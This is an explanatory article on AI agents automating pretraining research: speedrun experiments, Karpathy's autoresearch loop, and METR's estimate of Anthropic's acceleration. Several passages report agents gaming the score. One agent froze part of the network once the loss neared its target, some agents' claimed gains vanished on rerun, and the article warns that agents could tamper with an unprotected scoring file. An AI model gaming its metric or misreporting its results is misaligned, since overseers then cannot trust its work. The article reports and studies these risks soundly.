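Some gains persist in larger models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes MuonH, a variant of the Muon optimizer. At 1.2 billion parameters, MuonH was 20–30% faster than AdamW, while ordinary Muon was about 10% faster. MuonH started slightly behind, then took a lead that grew as training went on. At 8 billion parameters, it still finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. The researchers chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, so that comparison is weaker than the others.

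*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives an even more hopeful picture of the whole field. It summarises experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023, in which the savings from new algorithms grew as compute increased. The two findings are compatible because researchers remember the algorithms that worked at scale, such as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and forget the many that did not. But savings that grow with scale create a second problem for a team that tests ideas on small models, because it may reject changes that would only help in a large one.

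An agent can launch the larger runs, fit the curve in seconds and report the uncertainty. Deciding how far to trust the forecast takes more judgment, because the curve can't show faults that appear only at full size. The larger runs also use most of the compute needed to test an idea. If compute rises tenfold at each step, the last run uses about nine times as much as all the earlier ones combined.

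The last step is to decide whether the change goes into the big run. Moskovitz said his team passes its results to the people who make that decision, to reduce their uncertainty before they commit the compute. They have to consider changes together, because one can cancel out another's benefit. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the Chinese model Kimi K3 removed two earlier improvements because a new way of scaling the updates had made them useless.

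A mistake at this stage ties up many chips. Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 of them (Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*). OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth as much compute as a run of that size, but a big run still leaves fewer chips for everyone else's experiments.

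### How far agents get on their own

In mid-2025, agents could not even reliably reproduce other people's improvements. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents one speedrun record and asked them to reproduce the next. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini fell short of the human speed-ups, even when given a detailed explanation of the code changes.

Less than a year later, in May 2026, Prime Intellect had Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex work autonomously on the step-counting version of the speedrun for two weeks. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry. The two agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of chip time.

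METR (2026) asked in July whether agents were worth the money. It interviewed two of the contest's most successful entrants and estimated that a 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six agents up to $10,000 and five days each, starting from a record set in March. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. By METR's estimate, spending $10,000 on human work would have made it about 4% faster. GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the code.

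This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Experiments made up 70–90% of their costs in most runs, and METR thinks its setup encouraged waste by giving each agent constant access to 32 chips. The human figure leaves out chips, though the two entrants had spent only $3,000–4,000 each across all their records. METR's estimate of human effort is also very rough. If a 1% gain costs $10,000 of human time, Opus 4.8 was the better value up to about $14,000.

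The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas from the two best agents were good enough to accept, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading text, which it had found by timing each step. Opus 4.8 got most of its gain by giving the last stage of training a larger share of the steps. Both agents also tried tricks that exploited the target. For instance, GPT-5.5 froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the 3.28 target, which would be of little use to anyone training a different model.

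By August the best agents were much better. Prime Intellect ran 18 models for up to about eight days on eight chips, without internet access, and told them only that a better method existed. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, and the best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, closed 36%.

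Nearly all the models proposed similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The better ones experimented more carefully. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that were harmful individually but helpful together. Opus 5 retested a setting, found that it now helped, and set a new record. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful technique because of bugs in its own code.

Results still vary widely between tests. Prime Intellect cites another benchmark, Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents took about 2.7 days to recover less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months. Fable 5's best run took more than three times as long. Prime Intellect also doubts that methods found in this kind of contest would carry over to real training.

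Claude can run the whole loop on a 124-million-parameter model for a week and come close to the best human result. Outsiders can't repeat the test on a frontier model. *Athanor* (2026) describes a team of four Claude Opus 5.5 agents with eight chips each. It deals with post-training because that is the part of model development "open to study". The nearest thing to evidence from full-scale pretraining is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki wrote that AI had made "meaningful design contributions" to the company's most recent models. But he attributed most of the rapid fall in loss during 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute.

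### How much faster could a cycle go?

Suppose that people's work takes up 60% of an experiment cycle and training runs take 40%. If Claude makes the work ten times faster and the runs take as long as before, the speed-up for the whole cycle is

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/10) = 1 / (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2

Even if the work took no time, the cycle would be only 2.5 times faster (1/0.4). This is the standard argument that chips will limit what agents can do for AI research. The result depends heavily on the shares of time, which Anthropic has not published. If the work took 90% of the time, the same tenfold gain would make the cycle about 5.3 times faster. The calculation also assumes that chips are available as soon as the code is ready, which is unlikely when many researchers share them.

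However, agents can also choose fewer and better runs. If Claude needed half as many runs to find an equally good improvement, the run share would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and the cycle would be 1/(0.2 + 0.06), or about 3.8, times faster. But an agent that doubled the number of runs, as METR's wasteful agents might have done, would reduce the speed-up to 1/(0.8 + 0.06), or about 1.2.

Lin and colleagues offer the best evidence that agents can learn to choose experiments. They wanted to train a model to propose better experiments, but learning from real results would have taken 25,600 training runs and cost more than $16 million. Instead, they had GPT-6 Sol predict the results from records of real experiments, and occasionally checked its most optimistic predictions with real runs. They used 200 real runs in total to train Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. Its proposals brought an average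 gain 2.6 times as large as that from GPT-6 Sol's proposals.

Without regular checks against real runs, the predictor's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than chance, because the model in training had learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated. So prediction can replace many runs but not all of them. Lin and colleagues also tested only small models and single proposals, not a full research project.

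Agents can also test an idea in a simulation that uses little compute before starting a training run. Kimi K3 did this for part of the Muon optimiser and found settings that looked almost perfect mathematically, but they made the loss slightly worse in real training.

Economists make a version of this reply, which is that people change how they work when one part of it gets much faster. METR (2026) considered a researcher who used to spend half their time coding and now produces eight times as much code. The fixed-share calculation gives a speed-up of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8. A standard economic formula, which lets extra code partly make up for a shortage of other work, gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8. METR's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mainly speeds up the less important code. METR also warns that the new code may not be as valuable as the old. These figures cover only the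 researcher's time, not the wait for chips.

METR's later investigation at Anthropic found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That counts against the most pessimistic version of the chip argument. But the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't use the company's real shares in the calculation.

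## What had Karpathy already argued and shown about AI agents doing such work?

Karpathy had argued since 2017 that people would write less and less software by hand. In March 2026, two months before he joined Anthropic, he tried the idea on pretraining code with autoresearch.

### Three ways to write a program

Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* argued that neural networks are a new way of writing software, not just another machine learning tool. Programmers traditionally write explicit instructions in a language such as Python or C++, which he called Software 1.0. In Software 2.0, they describe the desired behaviour, often with examples of inputs and correct outputs, and a computer searches for a program that fits. That program consists of the network's parameters, which are too numerous for anyone to write by hand.

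He added Software 3.0 in a talk in June 2025. Here the prompt is the source code, as Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, summarised it.

Suppose a restaurant owner wants to sort online reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. A Software 1.0 program could count words from two lists:

```
score = 0
for word in review:
    if word in GOOD_WORDS: score = score + 1
    if word in BAD_WORDS:  score = score - 1
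favourable = score > 0
```

This program would classify "The soup was not good" as favourable, because "good" is on the first list. The programmer could add a rule that reverses any word shortly after "not", but then "not only good but cheap" would be classified as unfavourable, and someone would have to think of another rule for each such error.

For the Software 2.0 version, the owner collects several thousand reviews that people have already sorted. A very simple network has a weight for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. It adds up the weights for a review to get a total, s, and turns that into the probability that the review is favourable:

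p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the sorted reviews. The weights might end up at +1.5 for "good" and −3 for "not good". If the other words have weights near zero, the soup review gets s = −1.5 and a probability of about 18%. The owner had to find the examples but didn't have to write a rule about "not". The network will miss sarcasm if the examples contain too little of it.

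The Software 3.0 version is an instruction to a language model:

```
Decide whether the writer of this review would recommend
the restaurant. Allow for sarcasm. Ignore complaints about
parking.
```

This needs no examples or new training, and the owner can change the parking rule by editing a sentence. But each answer takes much more computation, the model may judge the same review differently on two occasions, and it is hard to find out why it misjudged a review.

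Karpathy gave his own examples at the investment firm Sequoia's AI Ascent event in spring 2026. His written version, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), includes a summary that he had a model write from the transcript. One example was installing OpenClaw, an agent program. An installer for many kinds of computer is normally a long script with a case for each. OpenClaw's users could instead paste a block of text into their agent, which looked at the computer and dealt with problems as they came up.

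Karpathy had also built MenuGen, an app that showed pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu. It read the text in a photo of the menu, sent the names of the dishes to an image generator and displayed the results on a web page. He later saw that a user could instead give the photo to Google's Gemini and ask it to draw the dishes onto the menu, and he said that MenuGen "shouldn't exist."

Trencseni objected that neural networks had not replaced ordinary code. Browsers, games and most business software still ran on it, but models now helped people write it, which he called "Software 1.5". This is still a fair description of programs that must give the same result every time. In the Sequoia talk, Karpathy expected networks to take over gradually and use ordinary code as a tool for exact tasks, though he offered this as an extrapolation and it would be a long way from today's software.

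The three kinds can also work together. In autoresearch, a person writes instructions in English, and an agent follows them by editing the Python code that trains a neural network.

### Why training code suits an agent

In November 2025, Karpathy's post *Verifiability* proposed a way to predict which tasks AI would automate first. He wrote that the best clue in the 1980s was whether someone could specify a task exactly, as with typing or bookkeeping, while the best clue with AI is whether a computer can check the result. A model can practise a task if it can start again after a failure, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each one. He thought creative and strategic work lagged behind because it is hard to check.

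Pretraining a small model meets all these conditions. A researcher can restore the old code after a bad change, a run can take minutes, and the loss on unseen text gives an automatic score. But an agent that edits training code doesn't practise in the sense Karpathy meant, because its parameters stay the same and the score only determines which of its ideas are kept. That makes the job easier, since a bad idea uses a few minutes of chip time and is then discarded.

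The argument has an awkward counterexample in Karpathy's own work. nanochat was just as easy to score in October 2025, when he found coding agents more trouble than they were worth on it. By the time of the Sequoia talk he had a fuller account, which the summary gives as a rough formula:

jump in ability ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Since the factors multiply, a model can be bad at an easily checked task if its developer did not train it for that task or had few examples. Karpathy suspected that GPT-4 got better at chess partly because OpenAI had included much more chess in its training data. The formula also fits his complaint in October that nanochat was unlike the code the models had seen. But the formula makes the theory less useful for prediction, because outsiders rarely know what a developer trained for and so have to test the model.

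A more serious objection is that an automatic check misses whatever it doesn't measure. Boykis (2017) pointed out that Karpathy had admitted in his original essay that networks can "silently fail", for instance by picking up biases from their training data. She thought the best way to understand software was to know how people had written it and to have the source code.

An agent had made a mistake of this sort in MenuGen. Its code matched purchases to customers by comparing the email address from Stripe, the payment company, with the one on the customer's Google account. The code was plausible and would pass any test in which the two addresses were the same, but some customers use different ones.

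Karpathy replied that people must still design the system, write the tests and understand what they are asking for. "You can outsource your thinking, but you can't outsource your understanding," he said. This is a good reply for pretraining, where researchers already trust the loss on unseen text as a demanding test, provided the agent can't tamper with that test.

### How autoresearch works

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes a simplified version of nanochat that trains on a single NVIDIA chip. The documentation begins with a spoof history in which swarms of agents have taken over research and the code has reached its 10,205th generation. The real program had about 630 lines of Python, and three files matter:

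- `prepare.py` downloads the text, trains the tokenizer and calculates the score. Nobody changes it during the research.
- `train.py` contains the model, the optimisers and the training procedure. The agent can change anything in it.
- `program.md` contains the agent's instructions in English. The human researcher writes and improves this file.

Karpathy kept the supplied instructions very basic. He expected users to improve them over time, add more agents and look for the "research org code" that makes the fastest progress.

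*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses autoresearch as a test for agents. In that test, the agent may not change the time limit, the data, the tokenizer, the amount of text in the test or the scoring function, and it can't install new software. It can change the model's size, the attention mechanism, the optimiser, the batch size and the learning rate schedule.

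The research then goes round in a loop:

1. The agent runs `train.py` unchanged to get a starting score.
2. It thinks of a change and edits the file.
3. It trains a new model from scratch for five minutes, not counting start-up time.
4. If the score is better than the best so far, it keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
5. It goes back to step 2 without waiting for a person.

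A run that crashes or uses too much memory counts as a failure, unless the agent finds an obvious bug that it can fix quickly.

The score is the validation loss in bits per byte. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) gives the calculation. If the test text has B bytes and the model gave its correct tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

bits per byte = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / (B × ln 2)

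Ordinary loss divides the same sum by the number of tokens, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. A model with four-byte tokens and a loss of 2.8 has 2.8/(4 × 0.693), or about 1.01, bits per byte. A model with five-byte tokens has a higher loss, 3.4, because longer tokens are harder to predict, but it has only 0.98 bits per byte and is the better predictor.

The fixed time limit lets the agent compare models of different sizes fairly and makes speed part of the score. If a new attention mechanism slows each step by 10%, the model gets through about 9% fewer steps in five minutes, so it has to learn more from each one to compensate. Karpathy expected about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. He acknowledged that the best recipe depends on the chip, so people with different hardware can't compare their results.

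Some agents could not keep the loop running. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026), a digest of AI news, reports that one user's Claude Opus 4.6 ran for more than 12 hours and completed 118 experiments, while GPT-5.4 did not follow the instruction to loop forever. Karpathy said that OpenAI's Codex could not run autoresearch properly in its current form.

### What the agent found

In one overnight run of the public version, an agent tried 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that in the better-known two-day run, the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a success rate of less than 3%.

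According to Karpathy's notes for nanochat's *Leaderboard*, that run used a "private version" of autoresearch, which made the changes on a 12-layer model, while the public version starts with eight layers. At 12 experiments an hour, a single chip would also have completed at most 576 in two days. Karpathy then applied the changes to the 24-layer model on the leaderboard, and the time needed to reach GPT-2's level on eight H100 chips fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

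In the *Leaderboard* notes, the only change to the training command is the amount of text, which Karpathy cut from 9.5 tokens per parameter to 8.7, a reduction of 8.4%. If the number of parameters stayed about the same, the new recipe also took about 2.7% less time per token. Roughly three quarters of the saving would then have come from learning more from each token, and the rest from faster processing.

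Most of the changes corrected or adjusted parts Karpathy had already written. Latent Space lists multipliers for normalised values, gaps in regularisation, attention settings, initial parameter values and the "betas" of the AdamW optimiser.

The multiplier was missing from the attention mechanism, which scores the earlier tokens and converts the scores into shares of attention. If two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, they get about 73% and 27%. Multiplying the scores by 3 first would give 95% and 5%. Without a multiplier, the model may spread its attention too evenly.

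Regularisation discourages a network from relying on very large parameters, and Karpathy had left it out for one group of parameters. The optimiser averages the slopes of the error over recent steps, and the betas control how many steps each average covers. That number is roughly 1/(1 − β), so raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it from 10 to 20.

Karpathy later ran a second round, which cut the time to 1.65 hours. Readers can use the leaderboard to compare these gains with those that people had made in the preceding weeks.

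| Change to nanochat | Found by | Training time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less precise arithmetic | Karpathy | 3.04 to 2.91 hours | 4% |
| Larger batches | Karpathy | 2.91 to 2.76 hours | 5% |
| A different dataset | another contributor | 2.76 to 2.02 hours | 27% |
| Autoresearch, first round | agent | 2.02 to 1.80 hours | 11% |
| Autoresearch, second round | agent | 1.80 to 1.65 hours | 8% |

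The agent's first round saved more than either of Karpathy's own changes, on code he had already tuned for months. But the largest gain came from a person who tried a different dataset, after Karpathy had tested several others without success. An agent following the rules of the public version could not have found that gain, because the rules did not allow changes to the data.

### Is it only automated tuning?

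Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a set of methods that Google, Microsoft and others had used for years to choose models and settings automatically. In the usual version, a person lists the settings and the values to try, and the program can test only those. Six settings with five values each give 15,625 combinations, so the program uses early results to decide which to test next.

Karpathy replied that older methods for designing networks were "totally useless by comparison", Kahn reports. An agent could write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and search the internet.

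In another exchange he conceded part of the point, saying that agents tended to do something like tuning without more specific instructions and that he had briefly considered calling the project "autotune". The first round supports the critics, since a conventional search could have adjusted the betas and the initial values if someone had listed them. The *Leaderboard* notes don't compare the agent with such a search on the same chips, so it is unclear which would have found those changes faster. The missing multiplier is a better example for Karpathy, because a person would have had to notice that it was missing before listing it.

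For the second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest that had inspired his leaderboard. The agent did more tuning and also wrote and tested new pieces of architecture. Two that helped were the smear gate, which mixes some information from the previous token into the current one, and backout, which lets the model remove part of what its earlier layers contributed before it makes a prediction.

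People had invented both. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* had already listed them among the contest's improvements in 2025, with estimated savings of 1.5 and 2 seconds. The agent adapted them to a different program and showed that they worked there. Researchers spend a lot of time on such work, so an agent that can do it is useful even if it invents nothing.

*Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent could improve the training of a network that finds solar panels in aerial images, but could not change the network's architecture. Under those rules, according to the paper, the loop is close to a search over settings, except that nobody has to define the possible changes in advance.

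### Are the gains real?

An agent that tries hundreds of changes will keep some that improved the score only by luck. If each useless change had a 1% chance of improving the score, the agent would keep about seven out of 700. It may also find changes that improve the score on one test text but help with nothing else.

Karpathy's check on the larger model is good evidence that the agent's changes as a whole were real improvements and did not just suit the validation text. Besides validation loss, he measured CORE, the 22 tests that set the GPT-2 standard. CORE scores are noisy, and seven identical runs of the previous recipe ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, with three below GPT-2's 0.2565. Five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.2690, up from 0.2571 before. If the new recipe is about as noisy as the old one, that difference is almost four times its standard error.

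This does not show that all 20 changes helped. Karpathy reported that they were additive, meaning that each still contributed when combined with the others. But together they gave a speed-up of about 12%, an average of 0.6% each, and a gain that small is easily confused with noise. The loop also tests each new change on top of all the earlier ones but never retests whether an early change still helps.

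A remedy is to remove the changes one at a time and measure the result again. Prime Intellect did this in its two-week speedrun experiment, where such tests made up about 5% of the runs. Some components in Claude's last stack of changes turned out to be harmful. Removing them and adjusting the remaining settings saved about 20 more steps.

Agents can also cheat, or at least do things their users don't want. Karpathy's instructions tell the agent to leave `prepare.py`, which contains the scoring function, alone, but his documentation suggests switching off all permission checks, so nothing stops the agent from editing it. There is no sign that it did, but METR's test in July, in which agents used tricks that helped only in reaching the contest's target, shows why people worry about this.

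*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether Claude Code and Codex pursued the intended goal or only the literal score when working on a program that identifies which verses of the Quran someone has recited. Both agents had the same starting code, instructions and budget.

Later systems better protect the test from tampering. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a system that keeps the scoring outside the code that agents can edit. In one task, the agents look for the fastest way to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy. A separate script times the training, so a recipe can't report a false time.

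### Do five-minute results carry over?

Short runs and small models can both mislead. In nanochat, for example, Karpathy had tuned the batch size on a 12-layer model and settled on about half a million tokens, but in February he found that a 26-layer model did better with a million. An agent working only on the small model would have had no reason to question the lower figure.

He dealt with that by adding a formula that calculates the batch size from the depth. The agent's changes still worked when he moved them from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, the only such move he reported, and he wrote that they had transferred easily.

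That jump takes about 64 times as much compute. nanochat makes its layers wider as it adds more of them, so the number of parameters grows roughly with the cube of the depth. Doubling the depth gives about eight times as many parameters, and the amount of training text grows in proportion, so the compute rises by about 8 × 8. This is a respectable test for a hobby project, but it is only one test, at sizes far below those of commercial models.

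### What others did with the method

Kahn quotes Karpathy as saying that a swarm of agents could improve any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, tried autoresearch straight away. He left it running overnight on a model trained with the company's internal data, and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments.

Lütke then applied a variant to Liquid, the program Shopify uses to fill in web page templates, with speed as the score. Willison reports that about 120 experiments made Liquid 53% faster on its benchmark and cut its requests for memory by 61%. Hundreds of people had worked on the code over 20 years. Willison thought the project's 974 automated tests had made this possible, since the agent could check at every step that Liquid still gave correct results. This is the best example of Karpathy's argument outside AI research, although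 a speedup in ordinary code is much easier to verify than an improvement to a model.

In the solar panel project, each run lasted an hour and the agent could make at most 24 attempts, including the baseline. The agent had to choose its attempts more carefully than in Karpathy's experiment, which left room for 680 failed attempts.

Companies are also building private versions. In *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system*, CLS (2026) wrote in June that the startup Recursive had set records on nanochat, the NanoGPT speedrun and a test of chip programming, using the same system for all three without task-specific changes. If so, the method depends less on Karpathy's particular program than the early results could show.

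Other researchers have tried teams of agents. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* compared a single agent with two kinds of team on the autoresearch task. In one, a coordinator collects up to three proposals from assistants in each round and adds its own. In the other, specialists in architecture, optimisers and efficiency take turns editing one shared version, and an engineer steps in only if that version crashes. The study counts failed proposals and total training time, which matters because a team can easily look better by running more experiments.

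Giving an agent more chips saves time but can use more computing in total. When one group gave an agent 16 chips, the agent reached the same result as one with a single chip in about an eighth of the time, so it used about twice as much chip time. The single-chip agent saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, while the agent with 16 chips had to start many experiments without that information.

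### From one machine to a frontier lab

In a March post that Kahn quotes, Karpathy called automating research in this way "the final boss battle" for frontier labs. He expected labs to have a swarm of agents tune small models, then to test the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones, with people optionally contributing "on the edges". His own program worked like one student following a single path, and he wanted agents to work like a whole research community. He admitted that doing this at full scale would be far more complicated but called it "just engineering".

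The savings explain why he thought the labs would bother. Eight rented chips cost about $24 an hour at the price given in *nanochat*. If his two-day run used eight chips, it cost about $1,150, excluding the agent. It saved about $5 each time someone trained the model, so it would take more than 200 training runs to recover the cost. A frontier run using ten thousand chips for ten weeks would cost about $50 million at the same price per chip, so the same 11% would save about $5.5 million the first time.

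A frontier lab can't get that saving by running the public Autoresearch program on more chips, because the program uses one file and one chip and has no code for dividing a model among machines. A lab's training code is orders of magnitude longer, as Karpathy acknowledged, and many teams depend on it. An agent that changes how the model stores its parameters might improve the loss but break the software that saves and restores the run.

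The range of model sizes is also much wider. Getting from Karpathy's 24-layer model to one like GPT-4 would take more than three jumps as big as the one from 12 layers to 24, and an apparent improvement could shrink or disappear at each jump.

Checking also gets slower as experiments get larger. At five minutes a run, one machine can test 288 ideas a day, but a lab that trains for ten weeks at a time can make about five such attempts a year on the same chips. By the standard in Karpathy's *Verifiability* post, small experiments are easy to automate because each attempt takes little time and compute, but full-size runs are not. Agents can do most of the searching at small scale, but decisions near full scale have to rest on very few results.

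Some of those decisions also depend on more than the score. Karpathy may turn down a faster recipe for nanochat if it makes the code much longer or seems too esoteric. He can judge this by reading a few hundred lines himself. At Anthropic, someone would have to make the same judgement about a much larger program, while agents propose changes faster than anyone can read them.

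## How much has Claude sped up Anthropic's research?

By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR made that estimate after eleven weeks with the company's internal data, and thought AI was responsible for most of the change. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic has also published much larger figures, up to 52 times, but they refer to single tasks or to what one person gets done. None of these figures is specific to Karpathy's team.

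### What Anthropic published in June

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out much of Anthropic's internal data in *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

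Engineers are also merging far more code. The daily amount per engineer hardly changed from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, and reached eight times its 2021–2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says the eightfold increase "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. It asked how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then its best model, compared with using no AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

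There is good reason to discount such answers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a METR trial from early 2025 in which AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower, although the programmers believed they had been about 20% faster. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the trial is a poor guide to how useful Claude is now, but it shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed. METR began a new trial in August 2025 but found the results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI.

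Anthropic also gives every new model the same programming test. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

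Anthropic warns that 52 is not a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have already worked hard on the code for Anthropic's big training runs, so Claude has much less waste to remove there. The test is better evidence of how quickly the models have improved at this one task.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement. It picked 129 moments in researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 where the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

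With 129 cases, chance alone could move either result by about eight percentage points. Opus 4.5 therefore drew with the researchers, and Mythos Preview beat them. But Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researchers did badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If every decision were of one of these two kinds, and p were the share of unhelpful ones, Mythos Preview would win overall only if

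0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.5

which requires p to be above 68%. Good researchers do not go wrong that often, so the result does not mean that Claude should take over their decisions. It might be useful for a second opinion when a project seems stuck.

Claude agents did best in a complete research project that Anthropic described in April 2026. They had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and a method has little value in pretraining research if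 it fails at full size.

The training-code test comes closest to the work of Karpathy's team, but even that leaves out most of pretraining research.

| Measure | What it refers to | Connection with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Share and amount of code | output of the whole company | no separate figure for pretraining |
| Poll of 130 staff | one person's output | research teams in general |
| Training-code test | one task | speed of training a small model |
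| 129 research moments | single decisions | some may concern training runs |
| Weak supervisor project | one project | none, since it concerns AI safety |

An agent can pass the training-code test without finding a better dataset, architecture or optimiser. Anthropic did not publish how much faster its pretraining loss was falling, or how much compute Claude's ideas had saved in a large training run.

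### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, and figures on efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning. thezvi also lists data on headcount, staff surveys and spending on agents. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the evaluators did not ask to use the unreleased models themselves. They therefore relied on Anthropic's records of what those models could do.

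Their main published measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original to combine many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is a poor way to follow progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. Epoch's index instead estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, using a relation of roughly this form:

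share of tasks solved = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty solves half the tasks. If a is 0.2, a model 10 points more capable solves 88%, and one 20 points more capable solves 98%. Each step is 10 points on the index, but the benchmark score rises by 38 percentage points in the first and only 10 in the second. Harder benchmarks show the later progress more clearly, and results from models tested on both the old and new benchmarks place them on the same scale.

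CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as writing that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the two years before.

The unreleased models mattered a good deal to this result. METR called three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. To compare them with public models, which have release dates, METR dated each one by the day when most employees got access. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its technical document for a small model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes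 METR's higher figure to the newer models. The later models also make it much less likely that Mythos was a single large jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, which, thezvi notes, someone could argue from public models alone.

### How firm is the 1.9?

The estimate is less firm than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to make assumptions about how difficult the tasks were, and different assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

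Anthropic's benchmarks are saturated, which contributes to this problem. In the example above, a model that solves 98% of the tasks is 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that solves 99% is 23 points above. A few badly written questions could easily account for the difference between 98% and 99%. The newest and strongest models solve the largest share of the tasks, so their positions on the index are the least certain, yet METR's conclusion depends heavily on these models.

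When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, making the comparison unfair to it. The published evidence does not show which is right.

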